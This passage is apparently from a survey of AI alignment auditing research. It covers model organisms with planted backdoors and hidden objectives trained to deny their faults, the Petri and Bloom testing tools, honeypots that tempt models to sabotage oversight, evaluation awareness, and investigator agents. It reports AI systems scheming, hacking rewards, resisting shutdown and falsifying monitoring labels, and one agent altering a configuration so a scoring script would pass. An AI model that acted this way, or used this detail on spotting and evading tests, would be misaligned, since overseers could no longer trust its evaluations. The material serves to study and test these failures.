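A high rate of the fault doesn't show that the intended trigger causes it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, therefore compare how often the model displays the fault when the trigger is present with how often it does so in matched cases without the trigger. For example, they trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. If such a model chose that diagnosis for 70% of women and 65% of otherwise identical men, it would mostly have learned to favour the diagnosis regardless of sex.

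Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the fault. Wang and colleagues give the example of two organisms that both showed their fault 71% of the time, although one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself. They recommend also measuring general knowledge, conversational ability, and whether the model's written reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original model's. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed measured how often the fault appeared, but three, including AuditBench, reported none of these other measures.

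Damage to a model's capabilities can change what auditors find, in either direction. When Wang and colleagues audited their medical models, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an audit result can depend on unintended damage to the model.

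An automated check found a serious side effect in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for any odd behaviour other than the planted faults. In 20.3% of them, the target model had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced the problem to a bug that left, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs with a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment in the paper. On a targeted test, the rate for the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

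Tests for the planted fault and for confessions had missed this bug, but the search found it because the judge model flagged anything unexpected. Agents could run the same search on every new organism, although someone would still have to work out whether an oddity came from a bug or was a normal effect of fine-tuning. Three of the corrected models retained 95.4% of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions, but they sometimes made up facts about PRISM-4 or went off topic.

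A second set of AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, seems to have worse problems. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 post, reports that 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, although neither name appeared in a system prompt. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden fault as an established fact. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's way of communicating, including its personalised praise. Such leaks help auditors, and a real schemer would presumably not produce them.

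Arcadia Alignment also found that one Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, which probably explained the decline, and that its core results came from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the drops in benchmark scores were small or expected consequences of the planted traits. These replies weaken the claim that the organisms are generally broken, but they don't explain the leaks.

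### Rebuilding Anthropic's hidden-objective model

The model organism in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a version of Claude, so outside researchers could not download it and test their own tools. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B and released both the model and its training data. The replication began with the original documents about reward-model errors. The original project had then used imitation and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these errors. Reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure, so the replication used a simpler method.

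For each prompt, the researchers generated six answers, four of them with instructions that encouraged the model to exploit the errors. A judge model counted how many errors each answer exploited. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They used DPO again to teach the model to hide its objective, and Claude devised ways to extract it.

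Like the original, the resulting model exploited errors it had never practised. It almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

The researchers also tried training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, which made it exploit the practised errors more than before but the held-out errors less. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, so imitation taught it to leave those errors alone. An agent that tested only the practised errors would have reported a success, but the test on held-out errors showed that the model had learned a set of habits without the general aim of pleasing reward models.

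The Llama replication also behaved differently from the original in ways that affect an audit. The original model sometimes gave itself away when auditors had it write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or continue a text about the assistant in the third person (11.4%). Both techniques almost always failed on the Llama version. The Llama version was only slightly more inclined to exploit new reward-model preferences described in a prompt than similar preferences attributed to someone else, and the difference could have been chance. The original showed a clearer effect. The replication wasn't independent, since at least three of its contributors, Marks, Treutlein and Nishimura-Gasparian, had worked on the original.

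Other researchers have reused AuditBench's two-stage procedure. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies it to four of the faults. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts it to study models that recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning. For that project, people designed a fictional world and GPT-4.1 wrote the documents that describe it.

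### Agents that build organisms themselves

Arcadia Impact has let agents do more of the work. Its researchers asked a group of Claude agents to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor had to survive later fine-tuning without making the model less capable. The agents devised training procedures and submitted the resulting models. A program then fine-tuned each submission in a fixed way and tested it on data the agents could not see.

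The score reached its maximum almost at once, so the agents created harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually produced backdoors that random fine-tuning did not remove. Arcadia then repeated the experiment with one fewer agent. The new group also concluded that the score was useless, built stronger attacks on its own models, and arrived at equivalent strategies.

Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the runs it has described. It thinks the agents were free to pursue what the researchers actually wanted because they could no longer raise the score. This is plausible, because agents in Arcadia's other runs wasted a lot of effort chasing scores. But two runs of the same task can't show that agents will usually respond this way to a score they can't raise. The agents also designed the harder tests they passed. The researchers had trouble checking the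 work because the agents' descriptions became increasingly incomprehensible, and working out what the agents had built could easily use up the time saved in building an organism.

Even in this run, people chose the kind of fault and the standard of success, so the run did not cover the whole procedure. No published project from 2026 appears to have agents carry out all five steps, starting with the choice of fault. Very few projects have them carry out most of the steps.

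There is better evidence that agents can do the fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve a model's performance by training it. Some agents wrote their own training data. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, made up health questions and answers to prepare a small model for a medical benchmark. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied also designed and ran training methods, though they did so to remove known faults.

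*PostTrainBench* reports an incident that shows a risk of automating the checks as well. Gemini 3 Pro trained a model using a different chat format from the one the scoring script expected. When the agent noticed the mismatch, it changed the model's configuration so that the script would treat the model as a different kind and apply the format used in training. The agent disclosed this in its final message. If an agent building an organism did something similar without disclosing it, a failed organism could pass its tests.

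Researchers who study model organisms still seem to use AI mainly as an assistant. Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate training data and used coding agents to help with programming, figures and a mathematical proof. They did not use generative AI to come up with the ideas or the framework for judging organisms.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers usually want to learn more from a model organism than whether a fault is possible. For example, they may want to know whether a tool that finds the planted fault would also find a similar one that arose in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the answer depends on the training method. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit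 of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the models displayed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability tools.

The tools' success varied greatly between training methods, and no ranking of the methods held across quirks, tools and base models. But quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding a separate round of training at the end.

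Quirks also became harder to find when a new model learned them by imitating an organism's answers. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly. Larger models with harmful goals may behave differently, but success on organisms built in only one way is weak evidence that a tool works in general. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make their organisms' faults easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

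The motive may also differ. Arcadia Alignment compares this kind of training to forcing someone to profess a religion. That person is probably quite different from someone who freely chose to believe. Similarly, a model trained to act as PRISM-4 may be playing a character from its training data without any goal of its own.

The concealment in AuditBench is also artificial. Its models deny their faults because researchers trained them to, using questions much like those in the test. A schemer would hide its goal because exposure would get in the way of pursuing it, and it might admit to a small fault to hide a larger one. Researchers can't tell these kinds of concealment apart from a low confession rate.

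Delegating the work to agents makes this gap easier to overlook, because a program can score every check in the procedure. An agent could make the fault appear more reliably, eliminate confessions and match the original model on every benchmark without producing any evidence that natural faults are similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that researchers could optimise them too far. Building more organisms doesn't solve the problem, since models made in the same way may share the same unrealistic traces.

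### The case for planting faults anyway

The main argument for model organisms is that researchers know what is wrong with them. Researchers often don't know what is wrong with a naturally misaligned model, and they can't easily control the other differences between models, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out.

How realistic a model organism has to be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes between worst-case organisms for stress-testing safety techniques, natural organisms that show how a fault could emerge from realistic training, and constructed organisms that have the fault by design. AuditBench's models are constructed. Realism matters less in a stress test, where the aim is to make the problem as hard as possible. If safety training fails to remove a backdoor, developers have good reason not to rely on that training, even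 though the backdoor was planted.

Failures on model organisms are therefore often more informative than successes. Szablewski and colleagues' tools struggled to identify several quirks even when they could compare the organism with the original model. Auditors of a new frontier model may have no such original, so these failures are a bad sign for real audits. Success with the original available would have been much weaker evidence that the tools would work in real audits.

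Medicine has a similar problem. Mice engineered to develop cancer typically get it when they are young and healthy, as the 2026 post *on model organisms 1* points out, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems. Biologists can't create a new species to see how it turns out, but with enough money and effort, AI researchers can rerun something like a company's real training process and see whether the fault appears.

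They can also try this on a small scale by training on data that never demonstrates the fault. For one organism in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, researchers trained a model on examples of confirming users' answers only when those answers were correct, then tested whether it would confirm wrong answers too. An agent could run many such experiments, varying the data and looking for faults that nobody had planted. These experiments would be harder to score than the AuditBench procedure because the agent would not know in advance which fault to look for.

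Agents could more easily test every interpretability tool on organisms built in many different ways, which Szablewski and colleagues also recommend. Their collection contains 61 directly trained organisms and 96 imitators. Producing such variants is repetitive, and a program can check that they all display the fault equally often. Testing a tool on them would show whether it works only on faults planted in a particular way. The variants would be most useful if some of the faults were introduced early in training, because Szablewski and colleagues expect such faults to be harder to detect.

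## Writing and running behavioural tests

To find out whether a target model will scheme, researchers have to put it in a situation where it could gain something by scheming. Building such situations by hand is slow, because someone must write every email, file and program output that the target might request. Language models can now invent the situation, play the people in it and grade what the target does.

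### From a seed instruction to a score

Many researchers use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Each test starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of the situation. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) includes a seed that calls for a codebase with a real bug and a test that no repair could pass. The user asks the target model to fix the code and leave the tests alone, and the researchers want to know whether it changes the test anyway.

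An auditor model turns the seed into a situation. It writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), describes the tools the target can use, and sends the opening request, posing as a user. When the target opens a file or runs a program, the auditor makes up the result. By default this goes on for up to 30 turns, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri in 2026. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy and evaluation awareness, citing the messages that support each score.

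If the target refuses to misbehave, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. The seed about the impossible test instructs the auditor to try other phrasings if the target behaves well, and to stop once it cheats. This makes Petri good for finding misbehaviour but poor for measuring how common it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour. Comparing models on the same seeds is more informative.

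In the first round of tests, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 frontier models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. It has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model. These results show that Petri finds problems, but they don't measure how many it misses. Anthropic's earlier agent for probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is some indirect evidence of how many Petri might miss.

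### Measuring one behaviour

For measurement, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a separate tool of that name. A researcher describes one behaviour and can add example transcripts. A model analyses what the behaviour involves, then invents scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor plays through each scenario with the target, without rewinding, and a judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

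elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

If 12 of 100 transcripts score at least 7, the rate is 12%. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, using tests they designed and generated in only a few days. The system prompt in the sabotage test, however, instructs the target to pursue a harmful side goal without getting caught, so a high score doesn't show that the target would do this unprompted.

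To validate Bloom's scores, Gupta and colleagues instructed a Claude model to display each of ten quirks, such as flattery and deliberately poor research work, and hid these instructions from the auditor and the judge. For nine quirks, the instructed model scored clearly higher than the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often, so this result probably doesn't reflect a flaw in Bloom. The test was fairly easy, though, because a model instructed to flatter people has no reason to hide the flattery.

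The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. The next-best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. Both models probably had an advantage over other judges, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by looking at these two models' mistakes.

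The choice of auditor can greatly affect the results. For the quirk of growing peppier during a conversation, the quirky and ordinary models differed by about one point with GPT-5 as the auditor and about six points with other auditors. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for a newer version built on Petri, therefore advises researchers to publish the full configuration with every result.

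Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that Petri's scores are just as sensitive and can shift by several points without any change to the target model. They tested four combinations of auditor and target. In one, letting the auditor draw on a real codebase cut the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3. Showing auditors transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of this increase, so the auditors seem to have learned little from the transcripts themselves. The abstract may have given them better ideas for tempting the target.

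Safeguards on commercial models caused practical problems too. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge because it refused so often, and they had to exclude GPT-5.6's tests of harmful compliance because a cybersecurity filter blocked many of them.

### Agents that write the whole test

Petri and Bloom give the models a fixed procedure to follow. In July 2025 Anthropic tried an evaluation agent with more freedom. Given a description of a behaviour, the agent designed a test, wrote the code, ran it and analysed the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. The same study's investigator agent had the harder job of finding a fault that nobody had described to it.

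Anthropic says that 88% of the tests "measure what they're supposed to", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Training a hidden loyalty into a model might also make its answers longer, and a test that actually measured length would then distinguish the two models. A person reading the transcripts would probably notice this, but the 88% figure doesn't rule it out.

The agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. Scheming is likely to be both, so the agent may do much worse on it than it does on average. Still, Anthropic used several of the agent's tests in alignment work on its production models.

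### Honeypots in real code

An ordinary Petri test uses a fictional codebase, and a capable target may notice this. The pipeline in *AutoHoney* instead generates honeypots for real production codebases. For example, a target asked to reorganise some code might get the chance to sabotage an oversight mechanism.

Because current models rarely scheme without encouragement, the researchers used prompted model organisms, which get their goals from the system prompt, planted documentation or cues elsewhere in the codebase rather than from training. The researchers placed honeypots in four codebases, tested several frontier models on them, and varied features of the situation by hand to see which ones mattered.

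The presence of a goal, the intensity of the threat and the breadth of the target's task all strongly predicted scheming. Urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than having one, and models schemed substantially even to promote mechanical pencils. This suggests the models would adopt almost any goal the situation supplied. The experiment therefore helps show which situations are dangerous once a model has a goal, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary training produces such goals.

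Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, but some schemed anyway. Those exceptions are hard to interpret. A model that believes it is being tested might misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake, or because it thinks the testers want it to.

### Making tests realistic

Evaluation awareness is the main technical difficulty in this work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of Petri audits in which, 17% to 21% of the time, some models said they suspected they were being tested.

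Some clues come from the environment, such as tool outputs that contradict each other or a user who behaves implausibly. Others come from the task, such as a chance for the model to prevent its own shutdown, which looks suspicious however well the auditor fakes the details. Petri 2.0, from January 2026, mainly addressed the clues from the environment. A second model checked each of the auditor's messages and had it rewritten if it seemed unrealistic. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seeds, adding concrete details and making the temptations less obvious. Together, the changes reduced voiced suspicion among Claude models by a median of 47.3%, which would take a model from voicing suspicion in 20% of tests to about 10.5%. The message checker alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

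An unwanted side effect of the changes was that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A low score can mean that the target chose not to misbehave or that it never noticed the chance. Judges should record which of these happened, since a run in which the target overlooked the honeypot is no evidence of good behaviour.

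Counting the suspicions a model voices also misses any it leaves unstated. Kissane and colleagues therefore showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was which. Their measure, the realism win rate, is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for real use, so random guessing would give a rate of about 50%. Comparing pairs works better than asking about one transcript at a time, because models sometimes confidently classify real use as a test.

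At first, the tests of reward hacking fooled Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the others, which is mildly reassuring about the older results. But when Slater and colleagues gave the same materials to their auditors, scores for reward hacking fell in three of their four combinations of models.

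More realistic surroundings helped little in high-stakes scenarios. In one where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials, rose to 15% with a rewritten seed, and reached 19.3% with both. Tests for scheming often have this problem because the target needs something important to gain. Kissane and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations about harmful topics for tests. If models are just as suspicious when the stakes are real, suspicion in a test may distort the results less than it seems. But it would be unwise to rely on this, since a schemer might not make the same mistake.

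In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried spending more computing power on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts four possible messages or tool outputs. A copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and after two rounds the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. This raised the realism win rate for every target:

| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
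|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Each model judged the tests it had taken, so a low rate partly reflects skill at spotting tests. In a related experiment, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook ordinary Petri tests for real use 66% of the time, while the much stronger Opus 4.7 did so 3% of the time. If this pattern continues, designers will have to keep improving their tests to fool new models as often as they do now.

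Ahlqvist and colleagues also developed an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt and tools it would ordinarily have. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes the released version. The add-on helped in coding tests, especially when combined with criticism and revision, but on its own it produced a statistically significant improvement only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The researchers then began some tests with the opening request from a real coding session, so that the task could not reveal that it was a test. With either method alone, the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%.

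In more realistic tests, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped approval steps in long tasks, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions. Some tests also drifted from their purpose. GPT-5.5 was a particularly bad critic in this respect, taking the test's aim into account in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

Asking the target for advice carries a further risk, because a scheming target could deliberately recommend details that its other copy would recognise as signs of a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no indication of this but did not investigate it. They also found more worrying behaviour when they spent the same computing budget on much longer tests, although those tests were less realistic. For current models, which seldom seem to game tests, longer tests may be the better use of the budget.

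### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a target model goes through 20 tests and never schemes. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher. A standard way to calculate how much higher is the Wilson interval. When no run shows the behaviour, the upper end of the interval is

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

where *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 runs this is 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%. A model that schemed in 16% of such situations would still have about a 3% chance of getting through all 20 without scheming, and a model that schemed in 5% of them would have a 36% chance. The simplest textbook formula, which puts the margin of error at zero when nothing happens, is useless here.

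| Runs, none with scheming | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Getting the limit below 1% takes 381 runs. Automation helps most here because an auditor can produce hundreds of transcripts overnight. Even a 1% rate would be high for a model that handles millions of tasks.

These limits hold only if every run counts and the judge makes no mistakes. If the target voiced suspicion in 8 of the 20 runs and the researchers exclude those, the limit rises from 16% to 24%. If the judge also misses half of all scheming, the limit roughly doubles.

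The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which repeats of one scenario are not. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios consistently brought out the behaviour and others consistently failed to, so a repeat often added little. Statisticians approximate the loss of information as follows:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of times each scenario is repeated, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). If 200 runs consist of ten scenarios with 20 repeats each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 19 independent runs, and the upper limit is back to around 17%. If none of the runs shows scheming, researchers can't estimate ρ from the results, so they have to assume a value or use more scenarios.

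Repeating a run also repeats any flaw in the scenario. If the auditor's fake files always reveal that it is a test, a schemer could behave well a thousand times in a row. The upper limit of 0.4% would then apply only to tests that the target recognises. New scenarios from the same auditor may share the flaw, so researchers should vary the auditor as well.

They can also run the test on a model known to misbehave. Anthropic's researchers try new seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily, to see whether the seed can bring out the behaviour at all. A model organism with a planted hidden goal can serve the same purpose. If it also passes, the test is probably too weak.

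### What people still decide

People still have to choose the definition of scheming, and an existing test's definition may not fit. Bloom defines self-preservation as acting to maintain the model's own existence, functioning or goals, often by resisting shutdown. A model could score high for openly objecting to being replaced or for secretly copying itself to another server. Only the secret copying would be scheming, so a researcher studying scheming would have to add concealment to the definition.

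Small decisions in the judge's instructions can have large effects. When Kissane and colleagues counted reward hacking, they told the judge to ignore any case in which the user had pressed the target to make the tests pass by any means. Without that exception, some transcripts would have counted as reward hacking.

Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge matched their labels more closely when it scored one dimension at a time than when it scored all dimensions together, which is Petri's default. The three judges that Slater and colleagues used agreed only moderately with one another (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge could even be dishonest, since Anthropic's summer 2026 case studies include models falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

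Choosing the scenarios may be the hardest part to delegate. When working on seeds, Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time brainstorming possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. A model can suggest hundreds more, but a person has to decide which would matter if the target were scheming. Slater and colleagues left out resistance to shutdown because it almost never occurred in their pilot tests. That was sensible for a study comparing auditors, which needs a behaviour common enough for its rate to rise or fall. But an agent that applied the same rule when designing tests for scheming would discard the rare behaviour researchers most wanted to find.

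## Running an alignment audit with an investigator agent

In an alignment audit, unlike a behavioural test, the auditor has no description of the fault to look for and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the target model. Investigator agents can run such audits cheaply and many times over, but they miss a large share of the faults even in models where faults were planted.

### The agent's loop

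An investigator agent works much as a person would. It chats with the target, notices something odd, thinks of a possible explanation, and chooses a tool to test it. It repeats this process, building on what it has learned, until its budget runs out and it has to write a report. In one run that Anthropic published in 2025, the agent used an interpretability tool, hypothesized that the target recommended bottled water too often, tested the hypothesis, and concluded that it was right.

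The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench keeps a research log and a separate list of candidate faults. After writing 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), it must cut the list to ten. A judge model then decides whether any of the ten matches the planted fault.

Giving every model the same fixed set of tests makes the results comparable, and if the behaviour never appears, the results put an upper limit on how often it could occur. An audit offers neither advantage, because each question depends on the last answer and two runs on the same model may go in different directions. But an audit can follow up on anything odd it finds. A fixed set of tests would miss the AuditBench model that gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, unless someone had thought to include a user from Anthropic.

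### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic had people run alignment audits before it had agents run them. In its auditing game of March 2025, four teams looked for the hidden objective of a model that exploited errors in reward models. Three teams found it, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Four teams are too few to tell how much of the success came from the data and how much from the skill of the people who had it.

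Four months later, Anthropic reported results from an investigator agent that audited the same model using chat, a search tool for the training data, and interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, single runs succeeded 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

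That is a big improvement, but it may be smaller than it should have been. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

This comes to 43% for four runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. So if Anthropic combined more than about four runs, the outer loop did worse than someone who could always pick out a correct report when there was one. Part of the shortfall is probably because the runs were not independent, since copies of one model with the same tools are likely to pursue the same wrong ideas. The rest would come from failing to recognise the right answer among equally confident wrong ones. In a real audit, choosing between ten plausible reports may be harder than producing them, because nobody can check every theory against the truth as the organisers of a game can.

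The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used for the final measurement. The company took steps against overfitting but still counts this as a limitation. The agents had problems a person wouldn't have, such as losing track of where they were in a long investigation, which makes them imperfect stand-ins for human auditors when testing which tools would help people.

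### Searching widely instead of deeply

Anthropic's red-teaming agent instead flags anything that looks concerning in hundreds of parallel conversations, without pursuing any one theory for long. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with only ten to find, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 89%.

During the assessment of Claude 4 before release, the agent also found a tendency that nobody had planted. Conversations drifted towards spiritual themes, a pattern Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This is better evidence that automated auditing can find natural oddities than finding any planted fault would be, although the model was not trying to hide this tendency.

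### Thirteen tool set-ups compared

We can't tell which tools an auditor should have from one game with one target, so Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of AuditBench's 56 models with each of 13 tool set-ups. One set-up had only chat, and the other twelve had chat and at least one other tool.

Three of the additions get the target to write outside its usual role. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. Each came in a plain version, in which the agent wrote its own inputs, and a scaffolded version, in which a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and returned the results.

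| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the planted fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The plain version of any of these | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the study were scaffolded versions of techniques that did not help in their plain form, so the whole gain came from having another model use those techniques properly.

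Scaffolded text completion did much worse on the harder models than its 58.0% average suggests. On models that had learned their fault from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter training, KTO. The overall average therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on example conversations. The hardest group combined example conversations with KTO. The average success rate for that group across all set-ups was 22.2%, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

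The likely explanation is that the document-trained models' training included 40,000 texts describing their own fault, so they sometimes produced similar descriptions when the agent gave them raw text to continue. A model that began scheming during ordinary training would presumably not have been trained on such descriptions of itself, so this technique may work less well on it. Sheshadri and colleagues had also refined their tools on 12 of the models, none trained with KTO, which may explain part of the drop on the KTO models. As they point out, nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model, so the 22% is as reasonable a guide as the 87%.

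Two features of the scoring make the agent look better than it would in practice. It had ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success even if the other nine were wrong. An agent that listed ten common faults without ever talking to the target would presumably be right now and then. And all 56 models had a fault, so the agent never had to conclude that a model was fine. (The blind audit by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in which a person and an agent together caught three saboteur models, also included two harmless ones.)

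However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when the study began. A stronger model might do considerably better with the same tools.

### Interpretability tools in an agent's hands

Five of the set-ups let the agent read or change the target model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next word.

The sparse autoencoder tool gave the AuditBench agent a list of the concepts most active in the target during 50 general questions, after a filter had removed those that didn't fit together. The logit lens takes the activations partway through the model and shows which words the target would produce if its computation stopped there. An activation oracle is a separate language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to shift the target's behaviour. Sheshadri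 and colleagues tried one pattern meant to make the target more honest and another taken from prompts that had drawn out confessions.

On the easiest group of models, access to one of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the KTO models, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

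Some striking individual results don't show up in the averages. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this fault in one run out of 16. With sparse autoencoders, it saw concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion, and neither needs access to the target's activations.

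AuditBench may understate the value of interpretability for detecting scheming. Most of the faults in its models show up in their writing when the right subject comes up, so a good enough set of prompts will find them. A schemer might show nothing until it had a real opportunity to act on its goal, in which case no prompt would expose it beforehand. It is unknown whether the goal could be detected in its activations during that time, and experiments on AuditBench's models can't settle this.

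### Why good tools often fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent during development, by asking a judge model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Tools that passed this test often did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents don't use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. In document-trained models, scaffolded text completion reliably found some faults that the agent with the plain tool found in only about 15% of runs. The agent also often used tools badly. Prefilling is useful because it can force the target to begin with words it would normally avoid, but the agent often chose an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

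Noisy tools also distract investigator agents. In the Petri set-up, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations from an earlier automated audit, most of which involved opportunities for sabotage. Agents with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted faults, such as self-preservation. The summaries raised the agent's success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on the model that withholds information to protect animals. Steering the target towards honesty hurt the agent's performance more, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had never learned, and the agent then investigated these false admissions.

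The third cause is that finding evidence is easier than thinking of the explanation for it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned concepts about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are close to the actual behavior, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries described the planted fault, a model growing increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy instead.

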